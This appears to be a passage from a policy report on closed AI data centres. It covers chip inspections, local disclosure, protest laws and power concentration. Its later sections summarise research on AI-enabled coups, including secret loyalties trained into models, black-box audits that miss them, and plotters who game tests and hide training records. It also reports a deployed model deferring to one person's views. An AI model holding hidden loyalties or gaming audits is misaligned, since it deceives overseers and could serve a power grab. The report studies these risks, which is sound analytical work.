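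Belfield would use access to chips as the incentive. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that complied with the agency's requirements could import the most advanced chips. He thinks this would work partly because the supply chain is concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes each have between six and 59 manufacturers.

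The agency would begin by testing models and developing common standards, and would run trial inspections of data centres only in the last of its five phases. Belfield expects that building the institutions could take years or decades. The incentive is also weakest for a country that can make its own chips. China already has a chip industry and is subject to American export controls, so its government might value guaranteed imports or might decide it can do without them.

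### Would inspectors carry secrets out?

Supporters of closed sites object that an inspector could be a spy. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. A company that keeps most of its own engineers out of the server hall has good reason to worry about an inspector from a rival country.

Arms-control treaties use managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that let an inspector check a fact without seeing unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country. The host may cover equipment, put away papers, log off computers and limit which inspectors see certain rooms. It can restrict chemical tests to checking whether banned or controlled substances are present. If it refuses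 full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access but allows similar limits to protect commercial secrets and information that could help someone build a bomb. Those limits must not prevent inspectors from checking for undeclared nuclear material.

New START shows that inspectors may need to see very little. Each side could count the warheads on a selected missile, and the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. According to NTI, each warhead had to have its own cover so that inspectors could still count them.

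Counting AI chips could work in much the same way. The operator could cover screens, take away phones and have its own technician open the racks, while the inspectors chose which racks to open and read the serial numbers. Reading serial numbers would not expose a model's weights, but an inspector could learn how much computing power a country had, or plant a listening device. The operator could insist on supplying all the inspection equipment, but then the inspectors might not trust it. One remedy from arms control is to bring several identical devices and let each side pick some at random to take apart.

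Inspectors might not need to enter the hall. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests moving selected chips to a neutral site after the owner has removed storage and other sensitive parts. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS could name a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to an American embassy or consulate. This would show which country the chip was in, though not which building. Remote video would also keep visitors out, but an operator might fake the footage with AI, so inspectors would have to ask staff to do unexpected things on camera.

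The objection is much stronger when inspectors want to know what the chips are computing. The most direct way to confirm a declared training run is to repeat parts of it, which requires the code and data, and sometimes the weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust to report only whether the declaration was true. They acknowledge that it would be hard to build, and that the code could be among a government's most sensitive secrets. Inspectors can count warheads without uncovering them, but there is not yet an equally simple way to check a training run without exposing its code and data.

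### Sites that nobody declares

A right to enter declared sites is of limited use if a country hides others. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where it failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme partly because it at first relied on routine inspections of known facilities. It now draws on a much broader range of information about each country.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could control a declared site, since they could have its power cut off as a last resort, and that monitors could track new chips from the factory. They are much less hopeful about finding existing chips in undeclared buildings, and predict that this part of an agreement would fail first as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips.

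Epoch AI had reportedly located the data centres holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, although it had traced 15.7 million to an owner. It later estimated that it tracks 46% of computing capacity, which is a different measure but still leaves more than half unlocated. Governments with spies and legal powers could find more than Epoch AI can from public sources.

The main difficulty is that satellites may miss small data centres, though they can reliably find those above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might be able to train a large model together. A country could therefore spread a forbidden project across buildings small enough for satellites to miss.

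Running a finished model takes fewer chips than training one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore concludes that checks on chip use would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff might reveal a hidden site. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, but these may be difficult to use in practice. No government is known to have requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the right has existed since 1997.

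*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that inspectors could start visiting data centres now, but the work needs many people and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding type of audit, which would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. No two rival governments have publicly tried even a simple chip count at a frontier site. Avellar and Grunewald suggest testing the methods through export controls first. For instance, random chip returns could begin in a few countries with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

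## The case for public visibility and local consent

Inspectors who counted the chips in a data centre would report to a government, not to the people living nearby. Residents, journalists and civil liberties groups argue that these neighbours, whose electricity bills may help to pay for the site's power lines, should be able to find out what the site is, watch it from public land and protest against it. Some also want local people to decide whether a company may build it at all.

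Someone could support public visibility and local consent and still accept guards, vetting and sealed rooms, because neither aim requires letting the public into the server hall. These aims conflict with security over activity around the site, such as photography, drone flights and protests on the pavement, and over what officials disclose before construction starts.

The argument about electricity bills has won wide support in the United States. In July 2026 a House of Representatives committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). Where such rules become law, residents have one less reason to demand a say, but the site still affects their air and water.

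### Secrecy before there is a fence

In July 2024 the council of Perry Village, Ohio, agreed to sell 163 acres of village land to a Californian developer, Province Group, for $8.4 million. Before the talks began, the mayor and key council members had signed non-disclosure agreements. Persuasion's *Data Centers Are Democracy's New Battleground* reports that few of the 1,600 residents heard about the plan until 12 June 2025, when the council approved zoning rules for a data centre. The project has since grown to 230 acres, a sixth the size of the village.

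Within two weeks, residents had gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, and the council withdrew the rules. In September it reinstated them under emergency provisions. Morris Beverage III, a Republican commissioner for the surrounding county, said the council did this to prevent another referendum, and accused it of trying to deceive its voters.

Developers have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, since news of a project can push up the price of neighbouring plots or alert a competitor. Those reasons are easier to accept when a farmer is selling the land than when a village is. In Perry Village, the agreements kept the public from hearing about the sale of public land.

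Florida and Oklahoma have since passed very different rules on disclosure. Florida's SB 484 lets companies keep plans to build or expand a data centre confidential for a year, and it doesn't ban non-disclosure agreements with state agencies. Governor Ron DeSantis had wanted stricter transparency rules, and the state Senate supported them but the House did not, according to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers*. Local governments in Florida can still regulate where data centres go.

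Oklahoma's HB 2992 requires developers to notify nearby landowners and local officials within 60 days of buying land for a data centre that uses 75 megawatts or more. The fine for missing the deadline is $1,500 a day, as Murphy reports in *Ratepayer Protections Signed Into Law*.

The events in Perry Village show how much the difference could matter. About eleven months passed between the sale agreement and the zoning vote, less than the year of silence Florida permits. Under Oklahoma's rule, the neighbours might have known by September 2024, provided that signing a purchase agreement counts as acquiring the land. If the 60 days began only when the sale was complete, a developer could sign early, complete late and stay silent in between.

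The fine is also small enough for a company that values secrecy to treat as a minor expense. A developer who stayed silent for a year after the deadline would owe about $550,000, while a 75-megawatt site full of AI chips would cost nearly $3 billion by Epoch AI's cost model.

Notice is of limited use if residents have no chance to respond. In 2022, officials in Augusta, Georgia, authorised a 200-acre data centre without a public hearing. Zakiya Mabery, who lives ten minutes' walk away, found out only after the approval and says she wouldn't have bought her house if she had known. *Data centers are forced on Black communities with little input, research shows* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports her case and cites figures from Harvard researchers. Communities blocked 66% of the proposed data centres that had a public hearing, while officials approved 80% of those that had none.

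These figures don't prove that hearings stop projects. Officials may hold hearings mainly for projects that are already unpopular, and a well-organised town may be better at getting a hearing and at winning the vote. There is stronger evidence that access to hearings is unequal. Communities that had one were nearly 80% white on average, while those without were roughly 60% people of colour.

### Who met ministers about Britain's AI Growth Zones

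In Britain the argument has centred on AI Growth Zones, areas where the government offers data centre developers faster planning decisions and help with energy. *Zoned Out* (2026), by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, examines who had access to the people designing the policy. (It is separate from the Harvard researchers' tool of the same name.) Spotlight sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 government agencies over 12 months, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Datacentre Policy* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. The requests covered July 2024 to June 2026.

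Businesses and their trade associations accounted for 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres, according to Spotlight's report. Ministers met two community groups, both after deciding to put a zone in the group's area. Neither ministers nor the most senior civil servants met any environmental organisations. According to europeanpowell, a newsletter whose author advised on the report, ministers met 137 businesses, some of them repeatedly, and had one meeting with a trade union, and businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministers' meetings. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 84%, which is a share of meetings and includes trade associations.

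Councils had little more contact than residents. The five zones affected ten local authorities and devolved governments, half of which had no communication with the responsible department's ministers or top officials before the government designated the zones, apart from their formal applications. The Welsh Government's cabinet secretary had a 15-minute video call with a junior minister. One of the two community groups, from Chapelhall in Lanarkshire, met the Technology Secretary on the day she announced the zone there.

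The only consultations with residents were run by developers. One, QTS, sent out 115,000 leaflets in the North East of England. Another, Vantage, asked people in Bridgend "why do you think data centres are important to Wales?", which is hard for opponents to answer because it assumes that data centres are important.

UA.News' *UK government held 137 meetings with businesses on data centres* reports that a government spokesperson replied in general terms, saying that data centres must create jobs, benefit communities, use clean energy and consume water responsibly, and that the authorities seek to work with industry, councils, environmental groups and communities. The spokesperson did not dispute Spotlight's figures in the reported reply. The article's headline wrongly gives the number of businesses as the number of meetings.

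A better defence is that a government seeking private investment has to talk to investors, and residents can object later, when a developer applies for planning permission. Spotlight also counted only contact with ministers and the top ranks of the civil service, so campaigners may have met more junior officials. But the count probably misses some business meetings too, because political advisers don't have to publish theirs. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* reports that the prime minister's business adviser met six large technology companies in a year, and that it took 12 months of information requests to confirm the meetings.

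*Zoned Out* is about access to ministers, which would not give residents a right to see inside a data centre. The report matters here because residents have to judge a project on what the government and the developer tell them, and some of that information was poor. When DSIT, the department responsible for AI, announced the Lanarkshire zone in *More than 3,400 jobs and targeted support for local communities*, it promised more than 3,400 jobs and a community fund of up to £543 million over 15 years. europeanpowell reports that the government later admitted, in response to a Scottish campaign group, that it had produced the jobs figure by scaling down a developer's figure for the North East of England. Publishing the source of the estimate at the start would have posed no security risk.

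Spotlight wants the government to publish environmental and social assessments for each zone and monthly data on its meetings with AI companies. It also wants a halt to new AI data centres until strict rules are in place. Germany, Canada and Ireland consulted the public on their national data centre strategies, and Spotlight credits those consultations with tougher environmental requirements.

### Should residents be able to refuse?

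The right to refuse a data centre goes much further than the right to know about it, and many American towns already exercise it through their control of land. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, the city council unanimously rejected a small data centre less than two weeks after the plan became public. Jefferson Public Radio reports that opponents across the country blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, and that more than 300 cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or temporary halts.

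Critics call this ordinary nimbyism, meaning that people accept data centres only if they are built somewhere else. Some energy industry commentators also say that national environmental funders are paying for groups that look local. Even if both charges are true, they don't weaken the case for telling residents what a company plans to build. They are better arguments against a local veto, since a country that needs data centres has to put them somewhere, and the places that refuse may be those where residents have the most free time and legal help. On the Harvard figures, a veto that only some communities can use in practice could push more sites towards places like Mabery's neighbourhood.

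Some opponents of data centres also object to local control. Salon's *"Local control" of data centers is a Big Tech con* (2026), an opinion article, argues that it favours developers, because small councils can't match the money and expertise of the largest technology companies. In August the council in Marietta, Georgia, approved a data centre by 5 votes to 2 while an overflow crowd chanted against it. The city had a six-month moratorium, but councillors said it didn't apply because the developer had submitted its proposal earlier. This argument favours a state or national moratorium over leaving each town to negotiate alone.

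In Britain, national government has more control. Since January 2026, ministers have been able to bring nationally significant data centres into a planning system that bypasses the local council, as the law firm WilmerHale's *Data Centers In The UK* (2026) explains. Ministers could already overturn a council's refusal on appeal. Buckinghamshire Council twice refused a large data centre on a former landfill site at Iver, west of London, but the government approved it in July 2025.

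Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, challenged that approval in court. The government had decided the project did not need a full environmental impact assessment, partly because the developer promised measures to limit its effects. But the planning permission did not make all of those measures binding. In January 2026 the government admitted a "serious logical error" and accepted that the court should quash the permission, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government 'blindly accepted' Iver datacentre environmental assurances, it is claimed*.

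The Iver case is good evidence for public visibility. The council and the government's planning inspectorate had both agreed that no assessment was necessary, and outsiders exposed the error by challenging the decision. The documents at issue were an energy statement and a sustainability statement. The National Protective Security Authority advises operators to keep sensitive design details off public planning websites, but an operator can withhold a site's cable routes and still publish how much electricity and water it expects to use.

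The British government's latest offer to residents is mostly about money. Its Data Centre Covenant of 28 October 2026 sets five tests that a "strategic" data centre must meet to get priority for grid connections and other state help. One is investment in local communities. Another, on security, includes sharing information with the government, but none of the tests, as described in Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), requires an operator to tell its neighbours anything. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland told Alexander (2026) that the covenant was "completely lacking in teeth". Engadget's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* reports that the minister for growth has said construction will continue because data centres are "essential infrastructure".

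Local opposition continues. A planned 600-megawatt site at Auchertool in Fife has drawn more than 1,600 objections, and in September the Scottish Parliament backed what TechRadar's *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities* calls a de facto moratorium on the largest data centres.

### Protest and reporting at the fence

People who lose the planning argument may still want to protest at the site, where the penalty for crossing the boundary can be severe. In 2024, Florida made it a felony to enter critical infrastructure that displays a no-trespassing notice. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, compared with the usual 60 days for trespass on private property there. The *US Protest Law Tracker*, maintained by the civil liberties organisation ICNL, describes the law as covering gas, electricity, water, mining and telecommunications facilities. As in Louisiana,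 it is unclear whether a server hall qualifies, though a substation on the campus probably would.

Alabama's law could also affect people who do not trespass themselves. Entering a marked area of critical infrastructure carries up to a year in jail, and interfering with operations while trespassing carries one to ten years. The state has extended the definition of a "person" to include non-profit organisations, so a group that helped organise a protest might face charges if some protesters trespassed. The law applies to a data centre only if part of the campus counts as critical infrastructure.

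Construction sites are a particular concern, because residents often protest while they still have a chance of stopping the project. Several Idaho bills would have punished people for blocking access to a critical infrastructure construction site, and some would have let the owner sue protesters or their supporters. The bills that ICNL lists from 2019, 2023 and 2024 all failed.

Reporters face similar risks, and their cameras and drones add others. Louisiana's drone offence applies whether or not the pilot films anything, and in Britain it is unclear whether someone may photograph a prohibited place from a public road. A freelancer on a local paper, without the lawyers a national newspaper can consult, may decide that a picture isn't worth the risk, even if a court would eventually have allowed it. This deterrent effect is real but hard to measure, because nobody records the photographs people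 choose not to take.

Supporters reply that these laws leave lawful protest alone. That is largely true of the American trespass laws. The offences in Florida and Louisiana require entry, so someone holding a placard on a public pavement doesn't commit them. But this protection is limited, because the legislature decides what is lawful. If Idaho had made it a felony to block a construction road, the people sitting in the road would no longer have been protesting lawfully, and even an express exemption for lawful protest would not have covered them.

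The reply is weaker in Britain. Police there can order people off public land beside a prohibited place, so a lawful protest can become criminal if the protesters stay after being told to leave. An officer would struggle to show that moving a few people with a banner was necessary to protect the country's safety or interests, but would have a better case if the protest blocked a gate that emergency vehicles needed. The power applies only if the data centre is a prohibited place, and protesters may have no way of knowing whether it is.

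The other reply, that threats to data centres are real, is correct. Someone allegedly tried to blow up a substation in Mesa, Arizona, and TechTarget's *Communities call for transparency in AI data center deals* reports that local opposition has sometimes led to violent altercations. But the charges in the Mesa case include arson and burglary, which were already serious crimes, so heavier penalties for trespass make the most difference to people who enter a site and damage nothing.

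Police still have reason to stop intruders early, because they can't always tell what a stranger beside a transformer intends, and an arrest for trespass may prevent an explosion. That justifies a power to arrest and remove people, but doesn't by itself justify a five-year maximum sentence for someone who turns out to have been carrying a banner. A law could reserve long sentences for people who damage equipment or intend to, much as Louisiana's terrorism provision requires an intent to intimidate or coerce.

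### What outsiders can learn without going in

A determined outsider can learn a lot about a large site without breaking any of these laws. Epoch AI's power estimates, which rely on satellite images and public records, fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in four out of five cases.

For Colossus 2, at an estimated 1,246 megawatts, that margin runs from about 890 to 1,740 megawatts, a range wider than San Diego's average demand. A resident could still use the estimate to see that the site is far larger than a typical 20-megawatt data centre, and to expose a developer who claimed it was typical. But the estimate isn't precise enough to settle an argument over who should pay for a new power line. The error is larger for the remaining one in five estimates.

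Permit filings can fill in some of the detail. Leitmotiv, a Dutch research consultancy, has analysed data centres' filings in the Netherlands, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box*. Such analysis is possible only if governments keep the filings public and someone has the time and skill to read them.

The European Union collects better figures than either method can provide, but it publishes only national totals. Since 2024 it has required data centre operators to report their energy and water use. Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed the same clause to keep each site's figures confidential, and the European Commission copied it almost word for word into the final text, as Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll*. Ten legal scholars told the investigators that the clause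 may breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that guarantees public access to environmental information.

The clause's stated purpose is to protect operators' commercial interests, and a competitor might learn something from a site's electricity use. As a security measure it would achieve little, because if a small research organisation can estimate a site's power from satellite images, a foreign intelligence service can presumably do it better. The clause most affects the neighbours, who can't run their own satellite monitoring and couldn't easily use it to work out how much water a site takes from the local supply.

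Satellite images and permits show much less about who uses the machines and what for. A resident who knew a building's size, power and owner might still not know whether it ran a shopping assistant or a model for the armed forces. In Britain, the building's use could determine whether it was a prohibited place, and so whether the police could order the resident to leave the pavement outside.

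## The case that closed sites concentrate power

A resident who can't find out what a data centre runs has to trust the people who know. At a closed frontier site those people might be a few executives and engineers, or a few officials. Some critics of closure worry about what such a group could do with the most capable AI systems if nobody outside could notice or object.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that small groups might use AI surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons to lock in their control over a society, and that access to the necessary data centres and computing power was unequal. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, complains that a handful of companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and how much of the technology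 everyone else can see. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies at the frontier, shares some of this concern. He ranked AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a source of danger, partly because they "control large datacenters", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### What a locked door contributes

The argument has four premises, and physical access is central to only one of them.

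| Premise | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|
| A small number of sites run the most capable systems | Ownership of chips, and the money to buy them |
| Few people may enter those sites or read their records | Physical access for the halls; company policy or secrecy law for the records |
| Those few can use the systems for their own ends, or alter them | Control of software, including accounts, model weights and training code |
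| Nobody else learns of it in time to object | Access to records and staff, and the legal power to act |

If all four hold, a few people gain power that nobody else can contest.

The premise about the number of sites is weaker than it sounds, because rival companies own the largest sites and closing one campus to outsiders doesn't give its operator a monopoly. The premise is stronger for a newly trained model, which may exist at only one or two sites for some weeks or months.

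Altering a model requires an account with the right permissions, which an engineer may be able to use remotely. Control of the models at today's commercial sites therefore depends little on who may enter the server hall.

Under the draft SL5 standard, people could use the protected network only from inside a Red Zone, so whoever issued passes to the zone would also control access to the software.

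Even then, a closed site would be only part of a route to lasting control. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* divides the danger into three parts, in which AI enables someone to acquire power, that person uses it to disempower most people, and the result becomes entrenched. A closed site might help with the first part by hiding it, but the other two would have to happen outside the site. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power should explain why the available means of correction would fail. Secrecy is one possible explanation, since courts can't stop a project they don't know about.

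### How a small group might seize a country

The fullest published version of the argument is *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, discussed it at length in an episode of the podcast AXRP, *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

Davidson began with ordinary coups. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a minority of the army can win by convincing the rest that the coup has already succeeded, for instance by taking over a radio station and announcing victory. But the new rulers still need people to run the country, and Davidson mentioned a junta in Ghana that handed back power after discontent spread through society. Capable enough AI could remove that need by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse.

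A head of state could openly order AI systems that obey one person. American soldiers are loyal to the constitution and would be very reluctant to help a president overthrow it. Davidson thinks that if robots replaced them, existing law might allow the government to program the robots to follow the commander-in-chief.

A company could instead train a "secret loyalty" into its models, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, before the army or civil service adopted them. Davidson thinks a secret loyalty in 10% of an army's systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

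Plotters might also keep the best AI to themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre opponents with weaker systems. Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough by itself. He expects plotters to use it mainly for advice on getting loyal AI systems into the army and government. The alternative, building an arsenal in automated factories outside the official forces, would require far more capable AI.

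A company trying to seize power would need secrecy much more than a president would. It has exclusive access to its new models by default, but would have to hide any loyalty it trained into them, perhaps for years. Davidson told AXRP that a new testing method might expose the loyalty long after release if somebody had kept a copy of the weights. The plotters would therefore want to lock up the weights, delete the training records and prevent any test they hadn't approved. To outsiders, locking up the weights would look like ordinary protection against theft. A president could demand obedient systems in public and give a respectable reason, so letting visitors into the server hall would do little to prevent this.

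A corporate plot faces other obstacles. An army would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems. A rival company might supply half of them, and contractors might notice something wrong with the designs. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, added that a company able to train a model to deceive everyone else should worry that the model is deceiving the company too. Davidson answered that the company could have private tests that it had never trained the model to pass. But he agreed that plotters who took this danger seriously would hesitate to put their model in charge of an army.

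Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and called the figure "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which would give 16%, and then wondered whether to add the company and government routes together. The figure is a useful record of how worried he is, but a lawmaker can't work out from it how much a particular rule would help.

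### The safeguards they ask for

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, check them for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, and to avoid merging frontier development into a single project unless other dangers make that necessary. They don't ask companies to open their server halls. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends some of the same measures but cautions that distributing powerful capabilities widely also carries risks.

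One of Davidson's suggestions would restrict access further. He wants companies to separate the staff who shape a model's behaviour from those who test it, so that plotters can't look up the tests and train the model to pass them.

Davidson also wants AI systems to follow the law in general rather than one leader. Filan objected that this might make countries too stable, since the American colonies broke British law when they declared independence, and Davidson accepted the point. A government that automates its army has to decide in advance, even if only implicitly, whom the machines will support in a constitutional crisis.

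### What researchers have found since

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that people can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into models with published weights. Black-box auditing, in which testers see only a model's answers, does not detect them. The paper adds that one deployed frontier model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) identifies the model as xAI's Grok and the person as Elon Musk, and notes that xAI called the behaviour "unintended".

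Neither finding describes anything close to a coup, and people discovered Grok's habit by using the public product, without visiting a data centre. The auditing result matters more here. If questioning a finished model doesn't reveal a hidden loyalty, auditors may need the weights, the training records or interviews with staff, all of which a company can refuse even if it allows tours of the building.

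In a December 2025 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said that gradual shifts could also leave a small elite in control of political and economic decisions. She favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one way power might become concentrated. If economic growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even when every country follows the same growth path. At 10% growth a year, for example, a country one year ahead of its rival has an economy 10% larger. If growth reaches 100% a year, the same one-year lead makes its economy twice as large. This could happen without a conspiracy, and inspectors who searched the leading country's data centres would find nothing improper.

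### A company that admits whom it likes

A private operator can turn away almost anyone without giving a reason. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which an executive exploits this by giving themselves and a few trusted researchers unrestricted access to the company's next model. Without proper oversight, the group starts using the model to gain power for themselves. Customers noticed odd behaviour in Grok, but they can't do so here because the model isn't on sale.

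The main check in that situation is the company's own staff. Davidson told AXRP that people at AI companies live in the wider society and would talk if their employer announced a coup. This check works best when many employees can see what the company is doing. The SL5 draft would let fewer people into the most sensitive areas and would restrict custodians of weights even after they left the job. These rules make sense against spies, but they could leave very few people able to report an abuse, all of them selected by the company.

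A company's control of its building still has limits. It can't imprison a trespasser, and it can't lawfully keep out police who have a warrant. Lawmakers can require it to keep records and show them to an auditor. These limits work only if the government is willing to act and isn't taking part in the abuse.

### A government that takes over the site

If the military or an intelligence agency controls a site, the people who use the AI may also command the guards and decide which records are secret. An employee who tells a newspaper about an abuse there could go to prison, whereas at a company they might lose their job. In Britain, the law on prohibited places would probably keep outsiders away.

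The government wouldn't need to own the machines. Davidson thinks a determined executive could gain a lot of control over how companies' AI is used, and that a few companies would be in a weak position to refuse. He thinks the danger is greatest in countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders already face few checks.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares today's light regulation of private companies with a "US National Project", in which the government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. Barnett and Scher are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. They judge that the project would cut the risk of misuse by malicious or careless actors from high to low, but would raise the risks of war and of a bad "lock-in", such as a permanent authoritarian regime, from medium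 to high. These are their own judgements about whole national strategies, which involve much more than who guards the sites. They consider both strategies unacceptably dangerous and want countries to work together to build the means to halt frontier AI.

Davidson is less pessimistic about state control. He told AXRP that a central project designed to guard against coups could be safer than the present arrangement, because so little now constrains either the companies or a president who wants their systems, though he would still prefer several regulated projects. A democratic government also has courts and a legislature that can demand answers from it, although secrecy may make it hard for them to know what to ask.

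### Would weaker security spread power?

Supporters of closure reply that an open site could give power to thieves and foreign states, which domestic voters cannot remove. *AI Behind Closed Doors* acknowledges that an insider or outsider who stole the system could attempt the same kind of coup as the executive in its hypothetical scenario. *AIs with Secret Loyalties* includes hostile states among those a model might secretly serve, so preventing tampering matters as well as preventing theft. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that if a country automates its army, a cyber-attacker might take control of its weapons as well as disable them.

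The risk of theft is a good reason to keep the guards and the vetting. A stolen copy would end the developer's monopoly, but its new holder would have no obligation to the public. That risk is a weak argument for excluding auditors with a legal mandate. A few named auditors, searched at the door and accompanied inside, would add some risk of spying, but much less than leaving the building unguarded. Most of the safeguards that Davidson and his colleagues want are compatible with strict physical security.

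### Several keyholders for one site

A site can be closed to the public without one person controlling it. Its rules might require several independent organisations to approve before anyone copies the weights, changes the training code or gives a small group unrestricted use of a new model. Requiring their joint approval only to enter the building wouldn't be enough, because someone with the right account could do all of these things remotely.

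This depends on the keyholders being independent. Suppose each of three keyholders has a one in ten chance of going along with an abuse. If they decide independently and all three must agree, the abuse has a one in a thousand chance of going ahead. If all three owe their jobs to the same chief executive, the chance could be close to one in ten. The SL5 draft's rule that two authorised people must always be present is therefore much more useful against a lone thief than against the company's leadership.

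Requiring unanimity would also let any keyholder block an urgent repair. Letting any three of the five approve an action would avoid this, but on the same assumptions the chance that at least three would be willing to abuse the system would rise to about 0.9%.

In Davidson's version, two companies would train their models separately and check each other's for secret loyalties. An army could let one company's AI control a robot and give the other's the power to shut the robot down. Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership to carry out frontier training at heavily secured sites. He thinks this could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology companies.

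The two designs conflict because Belfield's plan would eventually absorb the remaining projects, including the independent rival that Davidson wants as a check. The partners could still check each other, but an ally that relied on American chips and protection might struggle to refuse a request from Washington.

In principle, the most convincing reply to the concentration argument is that a closed site doesn't need a single controller, because several keyholders can share control. This works in practice only if the keyholders have different employers, control the software as well as the building, and can refuse without losing their positions.

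### Chips or doors?

Another reply is that power comes mainly from owning the machines. Belfield expected the cost of frontier training to exclude almost every company. Touring a frontier site would not give a citizen any more computing power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to the small number of cloud providers that control the infrastructure, and argues that advantages in data and computing reinforce themselves. Amodei also warned about companies' daily contact with very large numbers of users, whom they could influence. They could still do so if they admitted more visitors to their sites.

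If ownership is the main problem, competition law could instead limit how much computing capacity one company controls, or a government could buy capacity for universities and public bodies. Belfield suggests that only developers who accept oversight should be allowed to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. That would constrain companies but also give considerable power to the officials who grant permission.

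This reply rebuts the broad claim that closed sites themselves concentrate power, but it doesn't address secret use. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal what an executive is asking an unreleased model to do. Finding that out requires access to the company's records or staff. A right to enter the site helps mainly by letting auditors confirm that those records cover all the machines.

### The missing evidence

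There appears to be no estimate of how much closing a site adds to the danger. Davidson's 10% estimate covers every kind of AI-enabled coup in the United States, including those a president might attempt openly. An estimate for closed sites would require comparing companies with similar models but different rules on outside access, and there are very few frontier companies.

Companies could report some of the simpler missing facts, such as how many employees can change a model's training without a colleague's approval, who may use a new model before its release, and whether anyone outside management reads the logs. A regulator could ask for this information without learning anything about the weights. It would also help to know how often auditors with full access find a planted loyalty that black-box testers have missed, and how that changes as models improve.

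Research may be slow to fill these gaps. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours said it knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce this risk, and even fewer doing so full time.

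## How much of the danger a physical barrier removes

The four positions on closed sites rest partly on different guesses about how much fences, guards and vetting would reduce theft and sabotage. Nobody has published a measurement of this. The best place to start is RAND's 2024 list of ways to steal a model, which it compiled when it introduced its five security levels.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

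RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes 38 methods of attack in nine categories. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and used their views to score how likely each method is to succeed for each of five types of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and 5 means more than 80%.

The third column below shows whether a fence would help against each method. That is this report's judgement, as RAND didn't sort the methods this way. The averages are also this report's, calculated from RAND's scores. "Fence" means everything that keeps people out, including walls, locks and guards, and "vetting" means checks on the people who may come in.

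| Category | Methods | What bears on it | Average score, standard state operation | Average score, top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Neither | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Using stolen or guessed credentials | 4 | Neither | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Neither | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Going round the main security system | 3 | Neither | 3.7 | 4.0 |
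| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Neither | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Wiretaps, stray signals and isolated networks | 3 | Fence | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Physical access | 7 | Fence, for five of the seven | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Suppliers | 3 | Neither | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Recruiting or pressuring people | 5 | Vetting, for three of the five | 3.4 | 5.0 |

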